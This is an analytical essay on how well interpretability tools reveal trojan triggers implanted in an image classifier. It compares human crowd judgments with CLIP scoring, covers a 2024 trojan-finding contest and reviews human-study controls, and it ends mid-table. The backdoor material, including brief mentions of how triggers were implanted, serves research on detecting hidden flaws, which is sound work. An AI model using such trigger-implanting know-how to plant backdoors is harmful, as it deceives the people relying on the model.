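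CLIP can also rely too much on the background. *Concept Regions Matter*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, reports that CLIP and similar models are still vulnerable to such misleading associations. Their method groups the regions of an image into meaningful clusters, hides one cluster at a time and measures how the model's prediction changes. A synthesized patch often shows a vague object against an equally vague background, and only one of the two may be related to the trigger. Hiding each in turn could test which one determines CLIP's answer. Without such a test, background is only a possible reason for the low scores.

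Newer encoders recognise unusual pictures better than the original CLIP models. According to its documentation, InternVL, a later family of models, correctly identifies 73.9% of the pictures in a collection of sketches of ImageNet objects and 95.5% in a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, without any training on the task. Radford and colleagues reported 60.2% and 88.9% on the same collections for the best of the original CLIP models.

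This makes a newer encoder a more promising judge, but people drew those sketches and cartoons for others to recognise, which is not true of the tools' images. A better encoder also wouldn't fix the scoring problems, because the program would still average separate confidences and have to favour one of eight options.

### Naming the common feature without any options

In an appendix, Casper and colleagues also tried automating the judging without a list of options. They used BLIP, an image-captioning model, to describe five sets of ten natural photographs that SNAFUE had found. They then gave the captions to ChatGPT 3.5 and asked for one simple caption describing what all or most of the images had in common.

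These photographs came from a SNAFUE search for flaws in a ResNet-18, a smaller classifier with no implanted trojans, rather than from the trojan benchmark. Because there were no known correct answers, Casper and colleagues compared the summaries with their own view of what the images showed.

| Original label | Wrong label | What the researchers saw in the photographs | Summary from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
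| Envelope | Carton | Cats | Cats |
| Bicycle built for two | Tricycle | Young children | Children and babies |
| Great white shark | Killer whale | Black-and-white birds | Birds |
| Frying pan | Spatula | Parallel lines | No clear common theme |
| Rock crab | Fiddler crab | Red or orange cars | Vehicles, mainly cars |

The first two summaries are clear successes. The summaries for the birds and the cars name the object but leave out its colours, which are probably what matters most. Killer whales are black and white, which is an obvious reason why a black-and-white bird in a picture of a shark might change the label. An engineer who knew only that "birds" cause the error might test the classifier with a robin, see no effect and wrongly rule out birds.

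The procedure explains the failure with parallel lines. ChatGPT received only the captions, so it could not find a pattern that BLIP had not mentioned. If the photographs showed a fence, a radiator and a striped shirt, for example, a captioning model would naturally name the three objects, and its captions might be accurate without mentioning the stripes. A person who looks at the photographs side by side can notice the stripes whatever the objects are.

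Casper and colleagues judged that a human did clearly better than this combination of BLIP and ChatGPT. Five examples and an informal comparison show that the method loses important information, but they are not enough to estimate how often. The test was also relatively easy for a captioning model because SNAFUE's images are real photographs and usually have a coherent subject.

Moore and Shriver, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University and entered the 2024 contest, later applied automatic captions to synthesized images. Their method constructs a patch, with a penalty for looking like the target class. It then passes the patch to CLIP Interrogator, a program that describes images in text, and afterwards refines the trigger. For the smiley emoji in the trojaned ResNet-50, the program described a yellow object with a face on it. This description includes the colour, which the earlier summaries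 of the birds and cars left out, and would probably be enough for an engineer to try a smiley.

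## Whether people and CLIP rank the tools alike

A researcher choosing between tools only needs to know which ones reveal a trigger more often. CLIP's scores could therefore be far too low and still be useful if they rank the tools correctly. On the project's website, Casper and colleagues report that people did better than CLIP overall, but they do not discuss whether CLIP alone would have led them to the same tools.

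### How a poor judge can still rank well

The score that a judge gives a tool can be written as

S = u + c + e

Here u is the tool's true usefulness, meaning how well its images really show the triggers. The second term, c, is an error that the judge makes equally with every tool, and e is an error that the judge makes with this tool in particular. The difference between the scores of tools A and B is then

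S_A − S_B = (u_A − u_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The common error c cancels out, so the judge ranks the two tools wrongly only if e favours the worse tool by more than the real gap between them.

In an invented example, two judges score three tools. One takes 20 points off every score. The other scores synthetic images accurately but adds 25 points to photographs.

| Invented tool | What it shows | True usefulness | Harsh judge | Judge who favours photographs |
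|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Optimised patterns | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| B | Images from a generator | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | Photographs | 30 | 10 | 55 |

The harsh judge is wrong by 20 points on every tool but still recommends A, the best of the three. The other judge is wrong by only about 8 points on average but recommends C, the worst. Comparing average scores, such as 29% for people and 13% for CLIP, therefore can't show which judge would pick better tools.

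A judge may also shrink the differences between tools. The tools' average scores range from 12% to 47% when people judge and from 6% to 21% when CLIP does. Shrinking the differences doesn't change the ranking by itself, but a smaller tool-specific error can then change it.

People make tool-specific errors too, such as mistaking TABOR's static for jellybeans. If CLIP made the same mistake, it would agree with people and both would be wrong. Agreement with people is therefore good evidence for an automated judge only where the people had good reasons for their answers.

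### The two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a tool's two ranks and n is the number of tools, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

With only nine tools, two unrelated rankings can easily look similar by chance. The correlation between them must reach about 0.7 or -0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

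Calculating it requires knowing which CLIP scores belong to which tool, and the published record is unclear about this. In the paper's file, the human scores are labeled with the tools' names, but the nine rows of CLIP scores are not. Casper and colleagues describe one order of tools for both sets of results. However, a file can store a chart's rows from the top down or from the bottom up, and the two orders give opposite answers.

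| Tool | People | CLIP, if stored top down | CLIP, if stored bottom up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level adversaries, perturbed generator | 47% (1st) | 6% (9th) | 21% (1st) |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42% (2nd) | 9% (7th) | 18% (3rd) |
| SNAFUE | 39% (3rd) | 7% (8th) | 13% (5th) |
| Target CPPN | 37% (4th) | 12% (6th) | 12% (6th) |
| Adversarial patch | 30% (5th) | 18% (2nd) | 17% (4th) |
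| Inner CPPN | 24% (6th) | 17% (4th) | 18% (2nd) |
| TABOR | 18% (7th) | 13% (5th) | 7% (8th) |
| Inner Fourier | 12% (joint 8th) | 18% (3rd) | 9% (7th) |
| Target Fourier | 12% (joint 8th) | 21% (1st) | 6% (9th) |
| **Rank correlation with people** | | **−0.85** | **0.75** |

If the rows run from top to bottom, a researcher who trusted CLIP would have chosen target Fourier, whose images led only 12% of people to the trigger. If they run from bottom to top, CLIP and people agree on the best tool and on the three lowest-ranked.

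There are two reasons to prefer the second possibility that don't rely on its making the judges agree. Relying on that would be circular, since their agreement is the thing in question. The first reason comes from the scoring rule for the inner-neuron tools, which uses only the image that CLIP classified most confidently. If CLIP is very confident about an image, its confidence in the correct option will usually be close to 1 or 0. With the rows read from the bottom up, every score of the two inner-neuron tools is at least 80% or at most 13%. With the rows read from the top down, the inner CPPN has scores of 64%, 32%, 29% and 23%, which would be odd for images that CLIP classified with high confidence.

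The second reason is that Casper and colleagues dismissed TABOR and the two Fourier tools as unsuccessful, and they would probably have mentioned it if CLIP had ranked one of them first. This doesn't settle the matter, but the bottom-up order is more likely.

Even so, a correlation of 0.75 is much weaker support for CLIP than it looks, because it depends on two questions, the clownfish and the already suspicious sandwich. Without them, the correlation drops to 0.12, or to −0.31 if the rows run from the top down. In either order, the other ten questions give no real evidence that CLIP and people rank the tools alike.

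The target CPPN is fifth of nine tools, so its scores are certain if the rows run in either direction. Its images led 97% of people to the smiley emoji, 83% to the fork and 73% to the green star. CLIP's confidence in these triggers was 0%, 0% and 3%, so its scores alone would not have revealed one of the clearest successes in the study. People and CLIP nearly agreed on the clownfish (75% and 73%) and the sandwich (25% and 22%).

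### Types of trojan and individual triggers

Averaged over all nine tools, people and CLIP both scored natural-feature trojans highest, then patches, then styles.

| Type of trojan | People | CLIP | People, without clownfish and sandwich | CLIP, without clownfish and sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural feature | 40% | 20% | 39% | 8% |
| Patch | 33% | 12% | 29% | 4% |
| Style | 14% | 8% | 14% | 8% |

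Two unrelated judges would rank three types in the same order by chance one time in six. The agreement also disappears without the clownfish and the sandwich. CLIP's confidence is then lowest for patches and about equal for the other two types, while people's order stays the same.

The rank correlation between people's and CLIP's results for the 12 individual triggers is 0.37, below the about 0.59 needed for statistical significance. They disagree most on the fork, which people found second easiest and CLIP found third hardest. CLIP would therefore have been a poor guide to which flaws the tools can reveal, as well as to which tools reveal them.

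### Where tool-specific errors could come from

SNAFUE came third with people and either fifth or eighth with CLIP, even though its natural photographs are much closer to CLIP's training pictures than optimised patterns are. CLIP's scores therefore do not favour SNAFUE in the way that the second judge in the invented example favours photographs.

A possible explanation is that SNAFUE's pictures are most informative when a viewer compares them. Casper and colleagues describe two reasons a set of its photographs can be hard to interpret, with examples from their separate experiments on a smaller classifier. Sometimes the photographs have too little in common, as in a search for pictures that would make the classifier label damselflies as dragonflies. Sometimes they have too much in common. One set, meant to make the classifier label one breed of dog as another, repeatedly showed brown animals,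 eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered.

CLIP judges such photographs one at a time, so its answers would have varied with the incidental objects, and the average score would have been low. If this is right, CLIP's scoring favours tools that return ten versions of the same picture over tools whose ten images are varied. Nobody has tested this explanation on the trojan benchmark, but giving CLIP all ten images together would be an easy way to check it.

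The scoring rule for inner-neuron tools is a more definite source of error. CLIP ranks both of these tools higher than people do, whichever order the rows are in.

With the rows read from the bottom up, the inner CPPN ranks second mostly because of two scores that each come from a single image, 80% for the apple and 95% for the sandwich. If its other nine images on each of these questions had a confidence of 5%, averaging over all ten would reduce the two scores to about 13% and 14%, and the tool would drop to last place even with its other ten scores unchanged. Leaving out both inner-neuron tools raises the correlation between CLIP and people from 0.75 to 0.89, above the roughly 0.79 needed for statistical significance with seven tools. Part of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the scoring rule and not from what CLIP can recognise. However, leaving out these tools does not remove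 the dependence on two questions.

A tool's usefulness also depends on the flaw. Casper told AXRP that tools that are better at finding trojans usually have better priors, which are built-in assumptions about what an image should look like. An image generator trained on many photographs has strong priors. But he also pointed out that a tool restricted to familiar-looking images may be unable to show how a classifier behaves on unusual inputs. It might reveal little more than the generator's training pictures would.

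The benchmark's triggers are all familiar things, so it suits tools with strong priors. If the flaw were an unfamiliar pattern, the true ranking of the tools could be different, and a judge who favours natural-looking pictures, as people might well do, could recommend the wrong tools.

### How much 12 trojans can show

A tool's average score also depends on which trojans the researchers implanted. If we treat the 12 trojans as a random sample of those they could have used, the standard error of the average is s / √12, where s is the standard deviation of the tool's scores on individual trojans. A standard deviation of 0.3 gives a standard error of about 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

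For the four tools that rank highest with people, the spread is even larger, between 0.36 and 0.40, which gives standard errors of 10 to 12 points. The four tools' averages are within about 10 points of each other.

Every tool was tested on the same trojans, so it is better to compare two tools question by question and see how much the difference varies. The table makes this comparison for the perturbed-generator adversaries, the best single tool in the survey.

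| Perturbed generator compared with | Average difference | Standard error | Questions on which it scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine tools together | −1 point | 5 points | 6 of 12 |
| Retrained generator | +6 points | 13 points | 5 of 12 |
| SNAFUE | +9 points | 6 points | 10 of 12 |
| Target CPPN | +10 points | 10 points | 8 of 12 |
| Target Fourier | +36 points | 11 points | 10 of 12 |

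With 12 trojans, a difference should be a little more than twice its standard error to be taken seriously. Only the last difference meets that threshold. The survey can separate good tools from failed ones, but it can't identify the best of the good ones. The lead over SNAFUE comes closest, because it appears on ten questions, although it is less than ten points on five of them.

The retrained generator scored higher than the perturbed one on seven of the 12 questions. The perturbed generator had the better average only because it led by 97 points on the fork trigger. Without that trigger, the retrained generator would have had the highest average of any tool, by about 2 points.

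The case for combining tools has the same problem. Casper and colleagues' report on the 2024 competition cites the earlier study as showing that ensembles of methods tend to beat any single one, but omits its caveat that the lead was not statistically significant. The combined images scored higher than the perturbed generator on six questions and lower on the other six, and led by about one point on average. This is not evidence that the combination is better on average, but its greater consistency is still a reason to use it.

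CLIP's ranking is no more reliable. If its highest-scoring row belongs to the perturbed generator, that tool's score of 21% has a standard error of about 9 points, while CLIP's highest and lowest scores are only 14 points apart.

More participants would hardly help with any of this. Researchers would need roughly 240 trojans to tell whether the perturbed or the retrained generator is better, assuming the true gap is 6 points and the differences vary as much as they did in the survey. Paying people to judge that many would be expensive, whereas CLIP could do it cheaply. But averaging over more trojans reduces only the error that comes from which trojans were chosen. If CLIP's scores for a tool are consistently too low because the tool's images make sense only when seen together, they will still be too low with 240 trojans, even though the standard error will be much smaller.

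## The 2024 competition: crowd answers against the entrants' own guesses

The survey participants and CLIP both chose from a list of eight options. A contest on the same ResNet-50 also included the harder task of naming a trigger without a list. It ran from September 2023 to March 2024 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* sets out the rules for two challenges. In the first, entrants used a new method to make ten images or pieces of text for each of the 12 known trojans. The organisers showed these to 100 contractors in eight-option questions and offered $4,000 for the best entry that beat the earlier record of 49%.

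In the second, entrants had to name the secret triggers of four more natural-feature trojans "by any means necessary". They knew each trojan's target class, such as "drum", but not what made the network output it. Each had one guess per trigger, and everyone who guessed a trigger correctly shared $1,000.

### The five entries

RFLA-Gen2, an entry from UNIST in South Korea, builds on the retrained-generator version of robust feature-level adversaries. The team fine-tuned an image generator until its patches made the classifier return the target class, and penalised patches that looked like that class. They also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. A trojan can make a network confuse the target class with other classes that look like the trigger, so new confusions of this kind are a clue to the trigger. The team ran the training several times and selected the most effective patches.

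FEUD is the patch-captioning method by Moore, Shriver and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon. After the CLIP-based program describes the patch, a diffusion model (another kind of image generator) uses the description to help redraw it. Casper and colleagues considered FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the contest.

Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, adjusts pixels directly under very few constraints, to keep the images close to what the network has learned. It also pushes the images in a set to differ from one another, to raise the chance that some will show the trojan.

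TextCAVs produces no images. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, describe how it measures a classifier's sensitivity to a word. Let Ψ(c) be CLIP's vector for the word or phrase c. A trained linear layer h converts this into the kind of vector that the classifier computes just before its final layer. If g is the direction in which the score for a class rises fastest, the sensitivity of that class to c is

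S(c) = g · h(Ψ(c))

Nicolson's entry calculated this in both the trojaned network and a clean one, using a long list of words that a language model had suggested. For each target class, it returned the five words whose sensitivity had risen most in the trojaned network. For example, if "carrot" affects the "drum" score only in the trojaned network, carrots are a likely trigger.

The fifth entrant, Nguyen, used the existing tool SNAFUE and took part only in the second challenge.

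### The secret triggers

The table gives each entrant's guesses. Under each trigger are its target class and the share of images on which it works.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower, 24.2%) | Carrot (drum, 32.2%) | Chair (coho salmon, 17.6%) | Potted plant (punching bag, 40.0%) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
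| FEUD | Spoon | Basket (wrong) | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree (wrong) | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel (wrong) | White dog (wrong) | Boxing gloves (wrong) | 1 |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, which is impressive because someone guessing everyday objects at random would almost never be right. "Spoon" may have been easier to guess, because one of the published triggers was a fork, and an entrant with only a vague impression of something metallic might have thought of a spoon.

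Some of the wrong guesses were related to the target class. Boxing gloves are used with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum. The tool had probably found something that the classifier ordinarily associates with the target class, and without a list of options Nguyen had no indication that this was not the trigger.

In the 2023 survey, 77% of people shown SNAFUE's photographs chose the right option for natural-feature trojans. If Nguyen had had the same chance of naming each secret trigger, Nguyen would have got one or none of the four right only about 4% of the time. The triggers were different and Nguyen is one person, but the result fits the idea that a list of options makes the task much easier. But the other four entrants got 14 out of 16 (88%) right without a list, while the crowd got 81% right on natural-feature trojans with eight options and images from all nine tools.

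Unlike the crowdworkers, the entrants could run the classifier. An entrant who suspected chairs could collect photographs of chairs and see how the classifier labelled them. With a success rate of 17.6%, the chance that at least one of 20 such photographs would be labelled "coho salmon" is about 98%. The rules allowed such checks, so a correct guess does not show that the tool's output alone was enough.

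RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, the two methods that found all four triggers, both use a clean network for comparison. An engineer who suspects that an ordinary classifier has picked up a flaw in training usually has no copy without the flaw, so their perfect score probably overstates how well these methods would work in that situation.

### The crowd's order

RFLA-Gen2 won the first challenge and set a new record, as UNIST (2024) also announced. Neither the announcement nor the contest's results page gives the winning score, and the Casper and colleagues report mentions only a new record in its text and shows the scores in a chart. The score must be above 49%, but with only 12 trojans, a score of 52%, for instance, would not show that RFLA-Gen2 was really better than the nine older tools together.

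MIT CSAIL lists the four entries in the order RFLA-Gen2, FEUD, TextCAVs, Prototype Generation. This is the crowd's ranking, since Moore and Shriver (2024), in *FEUD = Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion*, report placing second, and Nicolson and colleagues report placing third.

The two judgements therefore rank FEUD and TextCAVs in opposite orders. The crowd did better with FEUD, but Nicolson named one more secret trigger than FEUD's makers did. Of the six possible pairs among the four entries, the two judgements agree on three and disagree only on this one. In the other two pairs, the entrants named the same number of secret triggers.

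The reversal depends on a single guess, "basket" for the carrot trojan. Together, the two entrants got seven of their eight guesses right. If each had a 7/8 chance of naming each trigger, their totals would still differ about 54% of the time. Four triggers are far too few to show that one method is better than the other for an expert.

It is also unclear whether the crowd really preferred FEUD, because a ranking does not show how large the gap was. Casper and colleagues report that no entry was at least as good as another in every respect, so even the fourth-placed entry had some advantage over the winner. There were also few entries. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a report on a later contest, calls participation in a 2022 trojan-detection challenge very limited, even though one track of that challenge had up to 18 teams.

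The two challenges also used different trojans. All four secret triggers were natural features, whereas eight of the 12 in the crowd's questions were patches or styles. A method that was poor at patches but good at natural features could have come third on the crowd's answers and still found every secret trigger. It would be fairer to compare the crowd's answers on the four known natural-feature trojans with the entrants' guesses at the secret ones, although that would leave only four triggers on each side.

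Still, there is good reason to expect TextCAVs to do better with an expert. Crowdworkers saw a fixed list of words for each trojan. If the list included several unrelated words, they could not ask which mattered or try another. An expert can type in a new word and get its sensitivity almost at once, and Nicolson and colleagues present this interactive use as a main advantage of the method. FEUD, by contrast, produces a realistic picture that a stranger can understand at a glance. A survey of strangers captures that strength but not the benefit of being able to test new words with TextCAVs.

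### Deciding which guesses count

The organisers marked the guesses at the secret triggers, accepting "wooden spoon" for "spoon" and "flowerpot" for "potted plant" but rejecting "Christmas tree". These decisions are sensible, but others were possible, since a flowerpot can be empty and a Christmas tree may well be a plant in a pot. If the organisers had rejected "flowerpot", RFLA-Gen2 would have had three correct guesses, leaving TextCAVs alone in first place. If they had accepted "Christmas tree", Prototype Generation would have tied with both for first place.

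For an engineer, a useful standard might be whether the guess would lead to the right experiment. Somebody who believed flowerpots caused the error would probably test photographs of flowerpots, most of which would include plants, and see the label change. Somebody who tested Christmas trees might see the effect in only some pictures, depending on what the network had learned to respond to.

The score for FEUD's captions can depend heavily on how strictly they are marked. Moore and Shriver list one generated caption for each of the 12 known trojans. Four name the trigger: the clownfish, the green star, the fork and the donut. Three more are close, describing the smiley emoji as a yellow object with a face, the strawberry as a piece of fruit and the sandwich as a hamburger. The other five miss the trigger. A strict marker would give the captions 4 out of 12 (33%), and a generous one 7 out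 of 12 (58%).

The marker decides how precise an answer must be in a free-answer test, but in a multiple-choice test whoever wrote the wrong options has already decided this.

### Why CLIP could not fairly judge these entries

The organisers could have saved money by using CLIP to judge the first challenge, but its results in 2023 were poor. It would also have created a new problem, because two of the four entries use CLIP to produce their output.

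With TextCAVs, the overlap is almost complete. The layer h is linear, so it can be written as a matrix H, ignoring a constant that would be the same for every word. The sensitivity is then

S(c) = g · HΨ(c) = (Hᵀg) · Ψ(c)

The vector Hᵀg is the same for every word, so TextCAVs ranks words by how well their CLIP vectors match one fixed vector in CLIP's space. CLIP does nearly the same thing when it matches captions to a photograph. Subtracting the sensitivities of a clean network changes that vector but not the form of the calculation.

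Suppose CLIP's vectors for "donut" and "bagel" are almost the same. TextCAVs will then give the two words similar sensitivities, whichever one triggers the trojan. If it returns "bagel" for the donut trojan, a CLIP judge will give the option "donut" a high score because the two vectors are so close. People might choose the donut too, but they could also notice that a bagel is a different thing and choose another bread on the list. The high CLIP score would partly measure how CLIP arranges words, rather than just what TextCAVs revealed about the classifier.

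FEUD has a milder version of the problem. It uses a CLIP-based description to guide the redrawing of a blurry patch, so the final picture is likely to match CLIP's interpretation of the patch. A CLIP judge would probably find such pictures clearer than people do. They would not always score better, because the benchmark's correct answers are fixed. If the description was of a banana but the trigger was elephant skin, the judge would choose something like a banana and be wrong. But the judge's errors would no longer be independent of the tool's, and they would affect FEUD and TextCAVs differently from the two entries that don't use CLIP, which can put the tools in the wrong order.

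Crowdworkers avoid this circularity, but they cannot undo a tool's mistake. When FEUD turns a misread patch into a realistic banana, people will see a banana too. An encoder trained separately from CLIP would also be a more independent judge, but the two could still share some mistakes if they had learned from similar internet pictures and captions.

### Style triggers again

Casper and colleagues suggest that the crowd may still have failed on style trojans because the tools were weak, because crowdworkers cannot interpret the triggers, or both.

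The captions from FEUD support the first explanation, at least for that method. None of the four captions for style trojans mentions the trigger. For the jaguar trojan, whose target class is the vizsla, a breed of dog, the caption describes a dog in the grass with a toy. For elephant skin, whose target class is ice cream, it describes a plate of food with bananas. FEUD seems to have found ordinary features of the target class or related things, despite its penalty for doing so. But a caption might have left out a texture visible in the patch, since captioning programs tend to name objects.

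A simple control could separate the explanations. Researchers could repaint ordinary photographs in elephant skin or wood grain, as they did to implant the trojans, and show them to crowdworkers with the same eight options. If people recognised the styles, the earlier failures would be due to the tools. If they did not, even a perfect reconstruction of the trigger would score badly with crowdworkers.

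Members of the winning team have since worked on the tools. In *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI*, a paper for a Korean data-mining conference, Yun, Jung and colleagues (2024) used image generators and style-transfer networks.

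## What forced-choice and free-answer studies show about human judges

The trojan surveys used only one kind of question, so they cannot show how much the question type affected the answers. Other researchers have varied the question type in experiments on units, which are single neurons or channels inside a network. Participants look at images that strongly activate a unit and try to work out what it responds to.

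These experiments test whether people understand units, not whether they can discover flaws. The networks had no implanted flaws, and a person could understand a unit perfectly without learning why a classifier fails. But the participants did much the same task as those in the trojan surveys. They looked at a set of strange pictures and decided what the pictures had in common.

### Choosing between two photographs

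*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested feature visualization, the method behind four of the nine trojan tools, on an older ImageNet classifier called Inception V1 or GoogLeNet. On one side of the screen, participants saw reference images that activate a unit very strongly, and on the other side, images that activate it very weakly. In the middle were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and participants had to pick the one that strongly activates the unit. This kind of test is called a two-alternative forced choice. Participants cannot abstain, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

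Ten participants picked the right photograph 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with natural photographs as references, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references and much more often very confident. Natural references may have helped more because they look more like the photographs that participants had to choose between.

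The researchers made the task as easy as they could, because they wanted to estimate the most that people could learn from the images. They took the photographs from the extremes of each unit's responses, and told participants after every answer whether it was right. In a second experiment, with 23 people, participants shown a single strongly activating image answered correctly only 65% of the time if it was synthetic and 73% if it was natural. People evidently benefit from seeing several images together, and CLIP could not benefit in this way because it judged the trojan images one at a time.

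The second experiment also compared lay people with participants familiar with this kind of network, and found no significant difference. Casper had argued that the trojan survey scores are probably a lower bound because experts would interpret the images better. An experiment with 23 people cannot rule out a modest advantage for experts, but it does not support a large one, at least when experts can only look at the images.

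### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave people a different task with the same network and the same kind of synthetic image. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch reduced the unit's response as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

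The study compared five groups of 50 crowdworkers. The group that saw synthetic reference images chose correctly 67% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 68%). The groups that saw natural photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot scored 66% to 67%. The group that saw no reference images scored 60%.

People reached that 60% by guessing from the photograph alone. Two simple rules each scored 63%: choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, and choosing the copy whose patch covers the plainer area. With the synthetic images, people scored about seven points higher than they did without them, and about four points higher than either rule.

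The crowdworkers did not cause the lower scores. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier two-photograph task online with some of the same units, people again did better with natural reference images than with synthetic ones. Two of the researchers took the new test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers.

The change of task explains the different verdicts. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Someone who concludes from the reference images only that it responds to dogs will correctly choose a photograph of a dog over one of a bridge. But that conclusion doesn't help if both pictures show the same dog, one with its eyes covered and the other with its tail covered. The experiment found no advantage for synthetic images in this second task, although they were expected to have one because they can show an eye without the rest of the dog, which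 photographs rarely do. So the same kind of visualization is clearly helpful but worse than photographs in the first task, and barely helpful but as good as photographs in the second.

Some of the low scores in the occlusion task may have come from hard questions. For some photographs, the two patches had fairly similar effects on the unit, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger.

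The eight-option trojan questions are closer to the two-photograph task than to the occlusion task, because a viewer with only a general impression can often pick the right option. An engineer often needs the more precise understanding that the occlusion task tests, as with the coloured circles in the bee patch.

Making the same task harder can change scores just as much. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the two-photograph task with nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. For two of the networks, they also tried photographs from slightly less extreme parts of each unit's response range, starting with the 99th percentile. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic references they fell almost to chance. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not necessarily the ones they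 understood best in the harder versions.

### Scoring above chance with uninformative images

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran the kind of control that the trojan surveys lacked. For two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 (the design that Casper and colleagues used for their trojans) and ViT-B/32, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by how much they activate the unit. Such images carry little or no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored 50%.

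On ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% across 2,480 answers, and on ViT-B/32, 46 people scored 53.6% across 1,840 answers. If the answers were independent, the 6.4-point gap is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The likely cause is that participants could still see the weakly activating images and reject the photograph that resembled them. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn, while the strongly activating ones have no easily named theme. If one of the two photographs shows corn, the participant can choose the other without knowing what the unit detects.

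Borowski and colleagues had also run a control without reference images, in which people scored close to 50%. But removing all the references also removes the weakly activating images, so that control could not have shown whether people were choosing by elimination. A useful control must remove only the information the test is meant to measure and leave everything else on the screen.

The published scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly easier to understand. The researchers calculate that the order reverses when the scores are measured from the new baselines, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above its own.

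Subtraction is not the only way to correct for a baseline, however, and the reversal depends on it. Suppose that participants really understand the unit in a fraction k of the trials, and in the others do as well as people in the control, who are right with probability b. Their score s is then

s = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (s − b) / (1 − b)

For ResNet-50, this gives (0.83 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 57%. For ViT-B/32, it gives (0.80 − 0.536) / 0.464, also about 57%, so the two networks are tied by this calculation. The control gives good reason not to trust the original ranking, but it does not show that the reverse is correct.

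### Elimination with eight options

*A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects in multialternative detection* (2013), a paper on perception experiments, treats guessing as a possible confound in forced-choice tests with any number of alternatives. But ruling out an option helps a guesser much less when there are eight. Rejecting one of two photographs settles the answer, whereas rejecting one of eight options raises the chance of guessing correctly only from 12.5% to 14.3%. Rejecting four raises it to 25%, and rejecting six to 50%.

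The trojan surveys also had no images of things the classifier does not react to, so participants could reject an option only because it did not look like the tool's images. This is often legitimate, since someone who rules out six options because the images show something long and metallic has learned something about the trigger. Such elimination is misleading when the images contain nothing of the trigger but happen to lead participants to rule out the incorrect options anyway, as Casper and colleagues suspected of TABOR's noise.

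Elimination can also lower a score, which may be one reason many of the trojan survey results were below chance. Colin and colleagues measured two baselines, both above 50%, but the baseline for a trojan question could be above or below 12.5%.

Their finding that two networks have different baselines also raises a doubt about comparing tools, because the baseline may depend on the tool as well as the trigger. Viewers chose from the same eight options for each trojan, but one tool might return grey noise and another colourful shapes, so viewers who learned nothing about the trigger would still reject different options. This difference in baselines could matter for gaps of 10 or 20 points between tools, but hardly for the very highest scores.

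### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that offer no wrong options to reject, and used these tasks to compare six vision transformers, a widely used type of image network. They tested features extracted by a sparse autoencoder rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that breaks up a model's internal activity into many patterns, ideally with one concept each. For every feature, participants saw a synthetic visualization, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph. The results therefore can't show how useful the synthetic images were alone.

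In the pointing task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to appear. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture and measures how the response changes. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and m the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is less than m

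s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click at the average heat thus always scores 0.5. Suppose someone clicks on a pixel hotter than 80% of the others. If the heat is spread evenly enough that half the pixels are below average (m = 0.5), the click scores 0.80. If the heat is concentrated in one small spot, so that 90% of the pixels are below average (m = 0.9), the same click misses the spot and scores 0.44.

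Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but a person clicking at random would average 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.50 in the first case and only 0.30 in the second. The scoring therefore somewhat penalizes models with concentrated features. Those models still scored higher, so this bias cannot have produced the result.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. To score a description's plausibility, the researchers cropped each of the nine photographs to the region where the feature was most active, then averaged the CLIP similarity between each crop and the description. To score agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

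The analysis used about 13,400 clicks and descriptions from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The first two models in the table learned from labelled pictures. The other four are foundation models, which are trained for many tasks.

| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
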